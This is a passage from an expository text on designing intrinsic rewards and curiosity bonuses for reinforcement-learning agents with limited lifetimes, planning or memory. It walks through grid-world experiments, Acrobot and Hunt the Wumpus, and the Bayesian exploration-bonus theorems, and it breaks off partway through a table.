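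The agent's internal reward consisted of three numbers: one for having just eaten a fish, one for having just eaten a worm, and one for neither. Sorg tried 39 values for each, or 59,319 combinations, and repeated the search for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps at intervals of 1,000. He dealt with optimistic starting values much as Singh and colleagues had. He compared the best reward with the designer's reward plus a constant *c*, which he tuned separately for each lifetime. With the constant added, a fish earned 1 + *c*, a worm 0.04 + *c* and anything else *c*.

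The best internal reward outperformed the designer's reward plus a constant at every lifetime length. For lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, its lead was small, and almost all of the designer's reward came from worms. At 26,000 steps, the best internal reward was one that makes the agent fish, and the lead grew sharply. Agents with the designer's reward plus a constant fished only when lifetimes were about 40,000 steps or longer. At those lengths, the lead stayed at around 450 units.

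The timing of the first switch follows from how long fishing takes to learn. An agent with the reward for longer lives needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish, and earns little in the meantime. An agent that eats worms earns at most 0.04 a step, or 1,040 in 26,000 steps. To match that in its remaining 14,000 steps, the fishing agent has to earn about 0.07 a step, or one fish every 13 or 14 steps. In a shorter life, it would learn to fish but die before catching up with the worm eater.

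| Lifetime in steps | Best reward for eating a fish | Best reward for eating a worm | What the agent mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 12,000 | None | Small reward | Worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Large penalty | Large reward | Worms |
| 26,000 and above | Large reward | Large penalty | Fish |

In lives of up to about 12,000 steps, the agent hardly ever catches a fish, so the reward for one makes little difference. Between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward favors worms and penalizes eating fish, even though the designer prefers fish. The agent now lives long enough to learn to fish but not long enough to profit from it. The penalty keeps it eating worms instead of learning to fish, so the designer gets more in total.

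Most of the protection may come from the large reward for worms rather than from this reversal, because a fish worth nothing would not tempt the agent either. The gain is also small at these lifetimes, because the agent with the designer's reward eats worms too. The choice of reward matters far more in lifetimes of 26,000 steps or longer. There the best reward ranks fish above worms, as the designer does, but it punishes eating a worm, which the designer values at 0.04. Each time the agent eats a worm on the way to the fish, it loses the chance to catch a fish. Without the punishment, the steady reward from worms would keep it from learning to fish at all. Similarly, at about 40,000 steps the best value of the tuned constant *c* falls far enough to make 0.04 + *c* slightly negative, which makes an inexperienced agent less inclined to go on eating worms.

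Random actions make fishing harder still. Sorg's agent chose at random on 10% of its steps, and one of its six actions was to eat. While carrying a worm, it had a 1 in 60 chance of eating it by accident at each step, or about 15% over a ten-step walk. If it acted at random on 30% of its steps, the chance over the same walk would be about 40%, and it would also wander off course more often. As Sorg raised the share of random actions, the best reward led the agent to eat worms instead of fishing up to longer lifetimes. The designer's values and the grid had not changed, so this shift was due to the agent alone.

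### How far a good reward carries over

The agent in this experiment does not know how long it will live, and Q-learning with a discount factor of 0.99 treats the future the same way at step 100 as at step 25,000. The designer does know, and the best reward for that lifetime makes the agent prefer either fish or worms. The same reward can be wrong for a different lifetime. An agent with the reward for 25,000 steps would earn at most 2,000 from worms in a life of 50,000 steps, while a fishing agent would earn about 2,700 at the rate estimated above. Using the reward for long lives in a short one is worse, because the agent earns very little if it dies at 12,000 steps.

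An agent's lifetime affects which reward is best for it because the designer's return includes the steps the agent spends learning. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), the agent attempts a task many times, and the designer adds up the task reward over all the attempts instead of scoring each one separately. An intrinsic reward that lowers the agent's score on early attempts by making it explore can therefore still be optimal if later attempts make up the loss.

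A reward that works well for one agent may also fail to suit another with the same lifetime. Singh and colleagues also studied a grid with food in one corner and water in another, where the agent cannot eat while it is thirsty. The designer cares only about hunger. Every reward that outperformed the best version of the designer's reward also penalised thirst, and the best penalty was 0.04. Performance fell quickly with larger or smaller penalties.

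In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues used a variant of this world to test how much the best reward depends on the agent. They trained Q-learning agents with 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by how much time the agents spent without hunger. Then they changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked the rewards again. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.07, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Changing the learning rate from 0.25 to 0.05 gave a correlation of 0.11. One reward led to about 94,000 steps without hunger with a discount factor of 0.8, but about 13,000 with 0.99.

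These rankings include many mediocre rewards, so a low correlation need not mean that the best ones differ. Booth and colleagues therefore compared the best rewards directly. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best reward for one setting significantly outperformed a leading reward from another. When they compared learning algorithms instead of settings, they found an exception, as two of the four algorithms shared the same best reward out of 107, which was the designer's own. A designer who has found a good internal reward for one agent should therefore expect to search again for the next, though that agent may not need an internal reward.

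Developers of language models face a related problem with training time. They often train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the language model to produce answers the reward model scores highly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that a language model can learn very slowly even from a reward model that ranks every answer correctly, if the answers it is likely to produce all get nearly the same score. The minimum training time in their theorem grows with the inverse cube root of the variance in these scores, so it is ten times longer when the variance is 1,000 times smaller. Another language model may learn faster from the same reward model if its likely answers get more varied scores. In experiments with models of up to eight billion parameters, a less accurate reward sometimes led to better results than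 the true one. The designer's reward has the same weakness in the first half of the late-food condition, where it gives the same score to everything the agent does.

### Too little time or too little computation?

These experiments largely isolate the effect of limited learning time. The boxes agent and the fishing agent observe everything relevant to what happens next, and they can store an estimate for every state and action. They don't plan, but they don't need to, because Q-learning reaches the best policy without planning if it has enough experience in a stable world. Singh and colleagues therefore say that intrinsic reward makes up for the agent's short lifetime in the boxes experiment.

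How much a short life handicaps an agent, however, depends on how much it learns from each step, and that depends partly on computation. A fishing agent that rehearsed steps in a learned model, as Sutton's maze agent did, would probably learn to fish in fewer than 12,000 steps, so rewarding fish would become the best choice at a shorter lifetime. Sorg suggests that slow learning in general is a computational limit. If there is an ideal way to learn from experience, and designers avoid it only because it takes too much computing, then a reward that speeds up learning makes up for a lack of computation.

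This argument applies better to the fish than to the boxes. In the late-food condition, the agent never encounters food in the first half of its life, so it could not work out from its own experience that the boxes will later be full, however much it computed. The search could find a reward for opening boxes because it scored whole lifetimes, including the half with food. An agent with unlimited computation would open empty boxes to get food later only if it started life believing that food might appear in them, and the reward takes the place of that belief for the Q-learning agent.

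## What rewards help an agent that plans or perceives poorly?

An agent with unlimited time may still never learn to act well, because it cannot look far enough ahead or because its picture of the world is incomplete. Sorg and colleagues studied such agents in five experiments in 2010. In four of them, the designer scored the agent by the average amount of food it ate over an unlimited future, so learning quickly did not raise the score. Any gain from a new reward therefore had to come from making up for a limitation that experience does not remove. In each experiment, the researchers put an agent with a particular limitation in a small world where that limitation hurt its performance, then searched for the best weights on a few reward features they thought might help.

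### Three corridors and a visible worm

The first world is a three-by-three grid. Walls divide its rows into three corridors, which connect only in the left-hand column. A worm lies at the right-hand end of one corridor. When the agent eats it, a new worm appears at the right-hand end of one of the other two. The agent can move in four directions or eat, and it always sees where it is, where the worm is and whether it has just eaten. It learns a model by counting how often each action leads to each result, and the model becomes accurate with experience.

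The agent is limited by its planning depth. The designer's reward is 1 in the step after the agent eats and 0 otherwise. On the longest trip, from the end of the top corridor to the end of the bottom one, the agent moves two cells left, two down and two right. It then needs one step to eat and one to receive the reward, so a depth of 8 is enough to plan every trip. An agent with this depth takes six steps to reach and eat a worm in a neighbouring corridor and seven for a worm two corridors away, or 6⅓ steps per worm on average. An agent with a depth of 0 acts at random and eats about one worm every 167 steps.

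An agent with a planning depth of 3 can predict the reward only when it is within one move of the worm. Everywhere else, all its actions have the same predicted return, so it picks one at random. Inside a corridor this is very inefficient, because three or four of its five actions achieve nothing.

Sorg and colleagues gave the agent a bonus for actions it had not taken recently:

R = w₁ · (1 if the agent has just eaten, otherwise 0) + w₂ · (1 − 1/c)

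Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took that action in that state, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights to search for. Before weighting, the bonus is 0 for an action the agent took on the previous step, 0.5 after two steps, 0.9 after ten and 0.99 after a hundred. It resembles Sutton's exploration bonus, except that Sutton's keeps growing and this one levels off. At a depth of 1, the bonus makes the agent work through its actions in each state in turn instead of choosing at random. At greater depths, it draws the agent towards parts of the grid it has neglected. The agent plans as if the bonuses were fixed, even though its own moves will change them, then recalculates after every step.

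The researchers searched for the best weights separately at each planning depth from 0 to 9, then tested those weights in 200 trials of 200,000 steps. The new reward helped a great deal at depths 1 to 7 but made no difference at depths 0, 8 and 9. In some cases, an agent with the bonus did at least as well as an agent that had the designer's reward and planned two steps deeper.

The same pattern appeared in the row of five cells. The bonus again helps by making the agent move systematically, not by giving it information.

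### A worm the agent cannot see

The second experiment uses the same grid and bonus, but the agent sees the worm only when they are in the same cell. Its planning depth is now practically unlimited, but it treats its current observation as a complete description of the situation. Its model therefore omits a useful clue from its past, that the worm cannot be at any corridor end the agent has checked since its last meal.

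Singh and colleagues ran the experiment with lives of 10,000 steps. Sorg and colleagues ran separate trials of 200,000 steps, so the figures in one column below cannot be converted into those in the other.

| Agent | Worms in a life of 10,000 steps | Worms per step in trials of 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Acts at random | 60.5 | 0.0060 |
| Designer's reward | 1.1 | 0.0000086 |
| Best internal reward | 408.7 | 0.0745 |
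| Tracks which corridors it has checked | – | 0.1153 |

With the designer's reward, the agent does far worse than chance. It eats about one worm in 10,000 steps, and on average fewer than two in 200,000. Suppose it wanders at random until it finds a worm at the end of the top corridor, on its fourth visit to that cell. Its model now puts the chance of finding food there at one in four, and at zero for the ends of the other two corridors, where it has never found any. The next worm must be at one of those two ends, but the agent steps out of the top cell and straight back in. Each time it finds nothing, its estimate falls, to one in five and then one in six, but never to zero, so the top corridor still looks better than the others. The worm stays put until the agent eats it, so the agent can repeat this almost indefinitely. Singh and colleagues say that the model "hallucinates" food where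 the agent has found it before. A random agent has no such belief, so it eventually enters the right corridor.

Planning further ahead does not correct the false prediction. In a later version of the experiment, Sorg found that agents with the designer's reward did worse if they planned several steps ahead than if they planned only one. A better internal reward helped both, but it helped the agents that planned further ahead much more.

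The best reward puts a weight of 0.989 on the recency bonus and only 0.147 on eating. An agent that steps in and out of the same cell repeats each action every two steps, so each step earns a bonus of about 0.49. An action it last took twenty steps ago earns 0.94. The difference is about three times the reward for a worm, which is enough to draw the agent away from a cell even if its model predicts food there. Without the smaller weight on eating, the agent would have no particular reason to eat a worm when it found one.

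The agent with this reward keeps searching all its life, as it should in a world where the food moves each time the agent eats. Bonuses that other researchers derived from Bayesian planning, by contrast, fade as the agent gains experience.

The agent in the last row of the table remembers which corridors it has checked since its last meal, and its plans account for what it will learn by checking the next one. It eats a worm every 8.7 steps, which is about as good as any agent can do, because checking the two possible corridors in the best order takes 8⅔ steps on average. The agent with the best internal reward needs 13.4 steps per worm, so it gets about 65% as much food, using a model that cannot predict where the food is.

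The agent that tracks corridors explores only as a means to an end. The agent with the bonus is rewarded for going where it has not been recently, which produces much of the same behaviour. Exploring provides useful information here, unlike in the experiment with the visible worm, and the bonus substitutes for working out which places are worth checking.

However, the bonus makes up for poor memory, not shallow planning. It even supplies some of the missing memory, because calculating c requires a record of when the agent last took each action. Sorg's later version supports this interpretation. The reward with a separate number for every observation and action worked well when the worm was visible but poorly when it was hidden, because that reward keeps no record of the past. A reward based on recency improved the agents' scores. The survey *Active Learning for Autonomous Intelligent Agents*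 (2014) suggests a similar view of artificial curiosity in general, that a different reward can sometimes make up for part of what an agent fails to observe.

### Places the agent cannot predict

In the next two experiments, the agent plans without a depth limit but has a model that is wrong about one part of the world. The model predicts the agent's next location from its current location and action, ignoring how the agent got there and where the worm is. This simplification is harmless in the three corridors, but Sorg and colleagues built two worlds in which it fails.

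In the Dark Room world, the worm alternates between the top right and bottom right corners. The direct route between them passes through a dark room of two cells, which look identical to the agent. Each move has a 10% chance of failing and sending the agent in a random direction. The side on which the agent leaves the room depends on which cell it is in, but the model treats the two cells as one place, so it predicts that an agent leaving the room will sometimes come out on the far side. With the designer's reward, the agent repeatedly enters and leaves on the same side.

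In the Windy world, a giant fan in one cell always blows away from the worm. Any move the agent makes in that cell has a 95% chance of failing, and when it fails, the wind carries the agent back. The agent's model does not include the link between the wind and the worm's position, so the agent keeps trying to push through when walking around would be quicker.

The candidate rewards had three parts. The first was the reward for eating. The second was a bonus for rarely tried actions, roughly proportional to 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of times the agent had tried the action. The third depended on how wrong the model had recently been about what the agent was doing.

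This last part has to distinguish a wrong model from ordinary bad luck. Suppose the model correctly gives a move a 90% chance of success. Each success counts as an error of +0.1, the difference between what happened (1) and the prediction (0.9), and each failure counts as −0.9. Over nine successes and one failure, the errors add up to zero. If the model is wrong, the running average of the errors can move away from zero for a while. The reward uses the square of this average, so errors in either direction count the same. Randomness alone has little effect on this average, so the reward largely avoids the trouble that Schmidhuber's first curious agent would have with leaves fluttering in the wind.

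In both worlds, the search selected a large negative weight for model error. Positive weights were also allowed, and would have made the agent seek out places it predicts badly, as Schmidhuber's first agent did. The table gives the weights and the number of worms eaten per step.

| Reward | Weight on eating | Weight on model error | Weight on rarely tried actions | Dark Room | Windy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
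| None (random actions) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0044 | 0.0018 |
| Designer's reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.0138 | 0.0335 |
| Best for Dark Room | 0.267 | −0.963 | 0.047 | 0.0895 | 0.0782 |
| Best for Windy | 0.219 | −0.975 | 0.048 | 0.0896 | 0.0806 |
| Rounded weights | 0.25 | −1 | 0.05 | 0.0896 | 0.0801 |
| Best possible while avoiding the trap | – | – | – | 0.0903 | 0.0826 |

The best reward cuts the time per worm from 72 steps to 11 in the Dark Room and from 30 to 12 in the Windy world. In both, it makes the agent take the longer route. The last row shows the best an agent can do while avoiding the dark room or the fan. In the Dark Room, an agent that kept track of which dark cell it was in would probably score higher by walking through, but Sorg did not build one.

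The agent gets a small bonus for rarely tried actions because it starts with a poor model of everything and has to explore to improve it. If it still cannot predict a place after trying it, the penalty for model error keeps it away, which Sorg compares to anxiety. A reward for prediction errors would be harmful here because the agent's model can never learn to eliminate its errors in the dark room. An agent searching for the hidden worm benefits from a reward that sends it back to neglected places, but this agent needs one that keeps it out of a place it does not understand. The claim that limited agents benefit from curiosity is therefore too general unless it specifies the limitation.

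Rewards can also make up for a wrong model in ways other than avoidance. Sorg gave agents in the three corridors a fixed map that left out the walls between the corridors. With the reward that has a number for every observation and action, agents at every planning depth he tested eventually reached the best possible score. They took more than ten times as long as agents that learned a correct map, and the agent that ignored the false map learned fastest. However, success with such a detailed reward is weaker evidence than success with a reward that has only three weights.

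### A swinging arm

The last of the five experiments uses Acrobot, a standard test problem that other researchers had designed. Two rods, joined end to end, hang from a fixed pivot, with a motor only at the joint between them. The agent has to swing the rods until the free end rises one rod's length above the pivot. The designer counts the steps the agent takes to do this fifty times, so learning speed matters again. The agent uses Q-learning, but it cannot store an estimate for every combination of angles and speeds because they vary continuously. Instead, it divides each angle and speed into bins and shares what it learns between similar combinations.

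The designer's reward is −1 for every step until the tip reaches the line. Sorg and colleagues searched for a reward that combines a constant with the tip's height, which ranges from −1 to 1 with the line at 0.5. The best reward was about the height minus 0.1. This reward helped at every resolution they tried except the coarsest, with two bins, where the agent's estimates were too crude to use the height.

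Under this reward, an agent that held the tip just below the line would earn almost 0.4 at every step. With no discounting, it would earn more by never finishing. The reward presumably serves the designer because holding the arm there is too difficult for this agent. A more skilful agent might need a different reward.

### Did the researchers choose features to suit the result?

These experiments may succeed because the researchers designed the problem and the solution together. They built four of the worlds to expose a particular weakness, and say intuition about that weakness guided their choice of features. In the corridors, the search had only two weights to set, so a reward could beat the designer's only through the recency bonus. Sorg later changed the bonus to depend on how long ago the agent had visited a location, regardless of what it did there, because this worked better in that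 grid.

A few hand-built worlds are therefore weak evidence that such gains are common.

Swapping the rewards between the Dark Room and the Windy world answers part of the criticism. The researchers had no strong intuitions about the exact weights, which might have depended on details of one grid. But the Dark Room reward achieved 97% of the best score in the Windy world, and the Windy reward did as well in the Dark Room as the reward chosen for that room. Rounding the weights made almost no difference either, so they were not finely tuned to one grid.

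The exchange does not test the choice of features or worlds, because both worlds used the same agent and the same three features, and each had a single trap with a safe way around it. The experiments did not include a world where the dark room was the only way to the worm. In such a world, a penalty for model error could keep the agent from its food.

Acrobot is a better test in one respect, because the researchers did not design it. However, they knew height was a promising feature, since earlier work on Acrobot had already used it as a reward.

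Bratman and colleagues, who counted the computing time spent on finding a reward, also tested a taxi problem from earlier research, in which the agent picks up a passenger and drives to a destination. When the agent had a correct model, adjusting the reward was the better use of computing time up to about 4 milliseconds per decision. With more time, the agent did better by keeping the designer's reward and planning more. When it had to learn the model, the method that had worked before did badly. In a larger dark-room world with a fixed but faulty model, adjusting the reward was better only up to about 2 milliseconds. They also tested the board game Othello, using a reward with one weight for each square. At the largest settings, agents that adjusted their rewards took nearly twice as long per move as ordinary planners that searched equally far. The reward-adjusting agents still won more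 often than ordinary planners given the same time per move.

*Deep Learning for Reward Design to Improve Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Guo, Singh and colleagues, 2016) responded most directly to the criticism that the features were hand-picked. The researchers used 25 Atari games and had a neural network learn the bonus from the screen pixels. The agent chose each action by simulating 100 possible futures, each 100 frames long, and adding the network's bonus to the points scored in each. The designer's reward was the game score. The network trained on each game for up to 5,000 plays or a million steps, and the researchers then tested the agent on 20 more plays.

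The bonus raised the score significantly in 18 of the 25 games, and more than tenfold in four of them. Calculating it took extra time, so Guo and colleagues also tested two agents that had no bonus but took about as long per decision. One simulated futures twice as long, and the other simulated twice as many. The agent with the bonus outperformed both in 15 of the 18 games. In *Q\*bert*, for example, it averaged 47,599 points, compared with 6,444 for the agent that looked twice as far ahead. The comparison doesn't count the time spent training the bonus, and the researchers did not train bonuses for games in which the ordinary planner already had a perfect score.

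These results are evidence that the general claim holds beyond convenient grid worlds, but they don't support curiosity in particular. The network received only the last four screens as input, so it could not reward the agent for going somewhere it had not been for a long time. In the examples the researchers examined, the network's rewards steered the agent away from dangers beyond its planning range. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, the network rewarded turning away from an approaching enemy, and in *Q\*bert* it penalised jumping off the edge of the pyramid.

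## Can a curiosity bonus stand in for planning to gather information?

The bonus that helped an agent find the hidden worm came from a search over weights, which didn't calculate the value of looking into each corridor. For another kind of limited agent, researchers have derived exploration bonuses mathematically. This agent assigns a probability to every environment it might be in and updates those probabilities correctly, but it lacks the computation to plan for how they will change. The theorems about this agent are the most direct formal argument for using curiosity to make up for limited planning.

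### Planning over future beliefs

Suppose a vole can eat 5 berries a day at its usual bramble. It has never been through the gap in the wall, but it believes there is a 20% chance of finding 10 berries every day on the other side and an 80% chance of never finding any. One visit will show which is true. The discount factor γ is 0.9 per day.

If the vole always goes to the bramble, its return is 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50. If it tries the gap first, it has a 20% chance of a return of 100. Otherwise it goes hungry for a day and then goes back to the bramble, which is worth 0.9 × 50 = 45. The average return is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 45 = 56, so the vole should try the gap first.

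A *Bayes-optimal* agent makes this calculation for every possible action. It starts with a *prior*, the probability of each possible environment, and treats its current belief b as part of its situation, along with its physical state s. An agent that does less computation plans in the average of all the environments it believes possible, as if its belief would never change. The two agents value an action a as follows.

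Bayes-optimal planning:

Q(s, b, a) = R(b, s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | b, s, a) · max Q(s′, b′, ·)

Planning with frozen beliefs:

Q(s, b, a) = R(b, s, a) + γ · Σ T(s′ | b, s, a) · max Q(s′, b, ·)

R is the average reward for the action under belief b, and T is the average probability that the action leads to state s′. The belief b′ is the agent's updated belief after it sees the result. The equations differ only in their last term, where the second replaces b′ with b and so leaves out the value of information. The agent that uses the second equation needs less computation. It still updates its belief after each real step, but it ignores future updates when it plans.

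With frozen beliefs, the vole expects 2 berries from every visit to the gap. Looking once and then returning to the bramble is worth 2 + 0.9 × 50 = 47, which is less than the 50 from staying at the bramble, so the vole never looks. This calculation leaves out the value of the information. There is a 20% chance that the vole would find 10 berries and stay, which would raise its later return from 50 to 100. Discounted by one day, that chance is worth 0.9 × 0.2 × 50 = 9.

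Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) point out in *BAMDP Shaping* that many standard learning methods, including Q-learning, have this fault. An agent using these methods acts as if its beliefs were fixed and it would follow the same policy whatever it discovered.

The full equation is hard to solve because it needs a separate value for every belief the agent might hold. If the agent has two actions, each with two possible results, ten steps can unfold in 4¹⁰ (about a million) ways. Some of these lead to the same belief, but an agent that keeps learning may never hold the same belief twice, so it can seldom reuse an earlier value. The frozen equation needs only one value for each state and action. *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction* (2022) proposes merging similar beliefs to make the full problem smaller, at some loss of accuracy.

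### Three bonuses

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2012), in *Variance-Based Rewards for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, kept the cheap equation and added a bonus to its reward term:

bonus(b, s, a) = β_R · σ_R + β_T · √( Σ σ²(s′) )

Here σ_R is the standard deviation of the agent's belief about the reward for action a in state s. The variance σ²(s′) measures how unsure the agent is about the probability that the action leads to s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The designer sets the weights β_R and β_T.

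The vole is unsure only about the reward, which has a standard deviation of 10 × √(0.2 × 0.8) = 4 berries. With β_R at 1, the gap looks worth 2 + 4 = 6 berries a day, so the vole goes through. One visit removes the uncertainty and the bonus with it, and if the vole finds nothing, it goes back to the bramble for good.

This bonus depends on uncertainty about the environment, and randomness alone does not sustain it. An agent that is sure a coin is fair gets no bonus for tossing it, although it cannot predict the next toss. The bonus also depends on the agent's whole belief about the environment, so an observation in one place can raise or lower the bonus elsewhere.

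Two earlier bonuses depend on n, the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, use β/√n. Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, use β/(n + 1), which shrinks much faster. After 99 tries, the first bonus is about 0.1β and the second is 0.01β. If the agent's prior treats every action in every state as a separate unknown, the variance-based bonus for uncertain transitions shrinks at about the same rate as Strehl and Littman's.

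*A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model* (2013) gives a reason why such bonuses can work. If an agent already knows its environment, it can plan optimally as if its beliefs will never change. If it doesn't, but favors actions that reduce its uncertainty, planning this way eventually does no harm.

### What the theorems guarantee

Kolter and Ng's theorem comes closest to showing that a bonus can replace planning to gather information, because it compares the agent with a Bayes-optimal one. Their agent plans H steps ahead, has a prior that treats each action separately, and knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1. One more observation of an action can shift its predicted probabilities by a total of at most 2/(n + 1). This limits how much the expected reward can change, and with β set to 2H², the bonus is always at least as large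 as the gain the agent could expect from updating its beliefs.

The agent therefore never undervalues an action by ignoring what it might learn from it. It may overvalue the action, but the bonus shrinks with each try. Kolter and Ng prove that, with high probability, the agent comes within ε of the Bayes-optimal return on all but a limited number of steps. This limit is proportional to the number of states times the number of actions times H⁶/ε², times a logarithmic factor.

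The variance-based bonus has a different guarantee, which is Theorem 4.1 in Sorg's dissertation. With probability at least 1 − 4δ, the agent's policy is within 4ε of the best possible return from its current state on all but this many steps, up to a constant factor:

Σ C(s, a) / (ε(1 − γ)²) · ln(1/δ) · ln(1/(ε(1 − γ)))

C(s, a) is the number of times the agent must try action a in state s before the bonus there becomes negligible, and the sum runs over all states and actions. C(s, a) depends on the prior. If the agent knows that its world contains no randomness, one try is enough.

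The proof uses Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can lie many standard deviations from its average. A large enough multiple of the standard deviation therefore covers the likely error in the agent's average model. Adding it to the reward makes the agent optimistic, meaning that it almost never underestimates an action's value. An optimistic agent either does about as well as it expects or reaches something it has not tried enough, and eventually no such things are left.

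The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, rewards between 0 and 1, and a correct prior, meaning that the environment is drawn at random with the probabilities the agent starts with. Sorg also assumes that trying one action never increases the number of tries another one needs. The agent in the proof differs slightly from the one in the experiments because it replans only when it has tried some action often enough.

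"Best possible" in this theorem means best for an agent that knows which environment it is in. That is a stricter standard than Bayes-optimality, and Kolter and Ng show that the two conflict. They imagine two slot machines. One pays 1 on three quarters of plays, though the agent does not know this rate, and the other always pays a known amount just below 0.75. An agent whose bonus shrinks faster than 1/√n has more than a 15% chance of having a run of bad luck on the first machine and never playing it again. The same can happen to a Bayes-optimal agent, since it stops testing a machine once it expects further tests to lose more reward than they gain. To be sure of finding the best machine, an agent has to test more than the information is worth to it. The variance-based theorem thus shows that curiosity leads to efficient learning, but not that it values information correctly.

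The theorems also require much larger bonuses than the experiments used. Kolter and Ng tested their agent on a small problem with H at 6, where their theorem requires β to be 72. The first try of any action would then earn a bonus of up to 72 times the largest possible reward. After trying a wide range of values, they used 2.5. In the wumpus experiment below, the best β_T for the variance-based bonus was 0.24. That agent has four actions and at least 64 states (16 cells and four directions to face), so with γ at 0.9 and δ at 0.1 the theorem would require a weight above 600,000, for a guarantee that holds with a probability of only 60%. With that weight, the agent would act almost entirely to reduce its uncertainty.

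*Bounded Optimal Exploration in MDP* (2016) points out that designers lose the guarantee when they reduce the bonus to a practical size. The theorems explain why a bonus of this shape can work, but the evidence that a moderate bonus does work comes from experiments.

The two guarantees also don't prevent an agent's curiosity from leading it into a fatal state. Both evaluate the agent's policy from its current state. Once it has fallen into a pit, no policy could do better, so every later step counts as optimal.

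### The Chain

Sorg and colleagues first used the Chain, a standard test with five states in a row. One action moves the agent a step along the row, or pays 10 if it is at the end. The other sends it back to the start and pays 2. On 20% of steps the agent slips and gets the result of the other action. The agent does best by always trying to move along, but the smaller reward is available at once and the larger one only after several steps without a slip. Sorg lists the rewards as 1 and 0.2, but the published scores match 10 and 2.

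The table gives the total reward over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 500 runs, for agents whose prior treats each action in each state separately. It also gives the results for the second test, Hunt the Wumpus.

| Agent | Chain | Hunt the Wumpus |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen beliefs, no bonus | 3,078 | 0.266 |
| Frozen beliefs, 1/n bonus | 3,430 | 0.293 |
| Frozen beliefs, 1/√n bonus | 3,462 | 0.291 |
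| Frozen beliefs, variance-based bonus | 3,465 | 0.508 |
| BOSS | 3,003 | 0.183 |
| BEETLE | 1,754 | – |
| Best policy in a Chain the agent already knows | 3,677 | – |

The variance-based bonus recovers 387 of the 599 points between the agent with no bonus and the best policy. Any agent that has to learn would lose some of the remaining 212 points, so the bonus recovers at least 65% of what was recoverable. The scores for the three bonuses are too close to tell apart, given standard errors between 20 and 50. That fits the theory, because with this prior the variance-based bonus depends on little more than a count.

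BEETLE approximates full Bayes-optimal planning by compressing the set of beliefs. Here it did much worse than planning with frozen beliefs. So an agent with limited computing power can do better by planning with frozen beliefs and a good bonus than by roughly approximating Bayes-optimal planning. The comparison somewhat favours the bonuses, because Sorg and colleagues tuned the bonus weights separately for each entry.

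The curiosity bonus helped less when the agent started with better knowledge. If the agent knew everything about the Chain except a single probability of slipping, it scored 3,642 without a bonus and 3,645 with the variance-based one. If each action had its own unknown probability of slipping, it scored 3,257 without the bonus and 3,637 with it.

### Hunt the Wumpus

In the second test, exploring can kill the agent. The agent starts in the corner of a four-by-four cave. One of the other cells holds the wumpus, a beast that eats the agent if it enters, and each cell has a 20% chance of containing a deadly pit. The agent smells a stench in cells next to the wumpus and feels a breeze in cells next to a pit, but it can't tell which direction either comes from. It has one arrow, which flies the length of the cave in the direction the agent is facing. Killing the wumpus gives a reward of 1, missing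 it or dying ends the episode with a reward of 0, and every other step gives −0.01. Each episode takes place in a new cave, so the agent cannot learn from a death.

The agent knows these probabilities and updates its beliefs correctly, but if the starting cell is safe, there are still 15 × 2¹⁵ = 491,520 possible caves. What the agent senses in one cell also changes the odds in others, and a count of past tries cannot capture this effect.

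Without a bonus, the agent walks in a straight line until it feels a breeze, then usually fires towards the largest unexplored area. The count-based bonuses hardly change this. Their best weight was 0.012, barely more than the penalty for a step. With large weights, the agent spent most of its time on safe actions such as turning in circles, because it earned a bonus for actions it had seldom taken in a given cell, even when it knew exactly what would happen. The variance-based bonus gives no reward for actions with known results. It draws the agent to cells where it will learn something, and it nearly doubled the score, from 0.266 to 0.508. It also worked well over a wide range of weights.

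The bonus and the designer's reward together lead the agent to take sensible risks. Sorg and colleagues adapted this version of an old computer game from a textbook by Russell and Norvig. The textbook describes a position with three unexplored cells within reach, two with a 31% chance of a pit and one with an 86% chance. The designer's reward steers the agent away from the most dangerous cell. The bonus does not counteract this, because the uncertainty about a pit is lower there, with a standard deviation of 0.35 compared with 0.46 for the other two.

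BOSS, which uses optimism without curiosity, did worse than no correction. It draws several possible caves from the agent's belief and plans as if the agent could choose which one is real. The agent turns and fires on the first step because the wumpus is in the line of fire in one of those caves.

The agent with the variance-based bonus is not optimal either. After working out where the wumpus is, it sometimes goes on to locate a few more pits. That information is useless by then because the agent could already shoot and end the episode, and each extra step carries a penalty of 0.01 and may bring it closer to a pit. The agent still gets a bonus because it is unsure where the pits are, and the formula does not account for whether knowing would help. For the same reason, it gets a bonus for being unsure whether a step will kill it, although it could not use that knowledge if it died. Sorg and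 colleagues did not run a Bayes-optimal agent in the cave, so the total reward lost to these errors is unknown.

### When is the bonus equal to the value of information?

An exact bonus exists for one class of problems. Kolter and Ng note that Bayes-optimal planning is tractable for slot-machine problems, in which the agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs and its physical state never changes. The statistician John Gittins showed that the agent can act optimally by giving each option a number, now called its *Gittins index*, and always taking the option with the highest one. The index is the fixed payment per round that would be as good as the chance to try the option. Subtracting the option's average payoff from its index gives the exact exploration bonus.

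The vole's choice is such a problem. Let p be the probability of finding 10 berries beyond the gap, and let λ be the fixed daily payment. If the vole looks and finds nothing, it takes λ from the next day on, so looking and taking the payment are equally good when λ = 10p + (1 − p)γλ. With p at 0.2 and γ at 0.9, λ is about 7.1. The average payoff from looking is 2, so the exact bonus is 5.1.

The table compares this with a variance-based bonus (β_R = 1) and a count-based bonus of 4/(n + 1). Each entry is the number of berries a first visit appears to be worth, and the vole goes if that number exceeds the 5 berries at the bramble.

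| What the vole believes is beyond the gap | γ | Exact bonus | Variance-based bonus | Count-based bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
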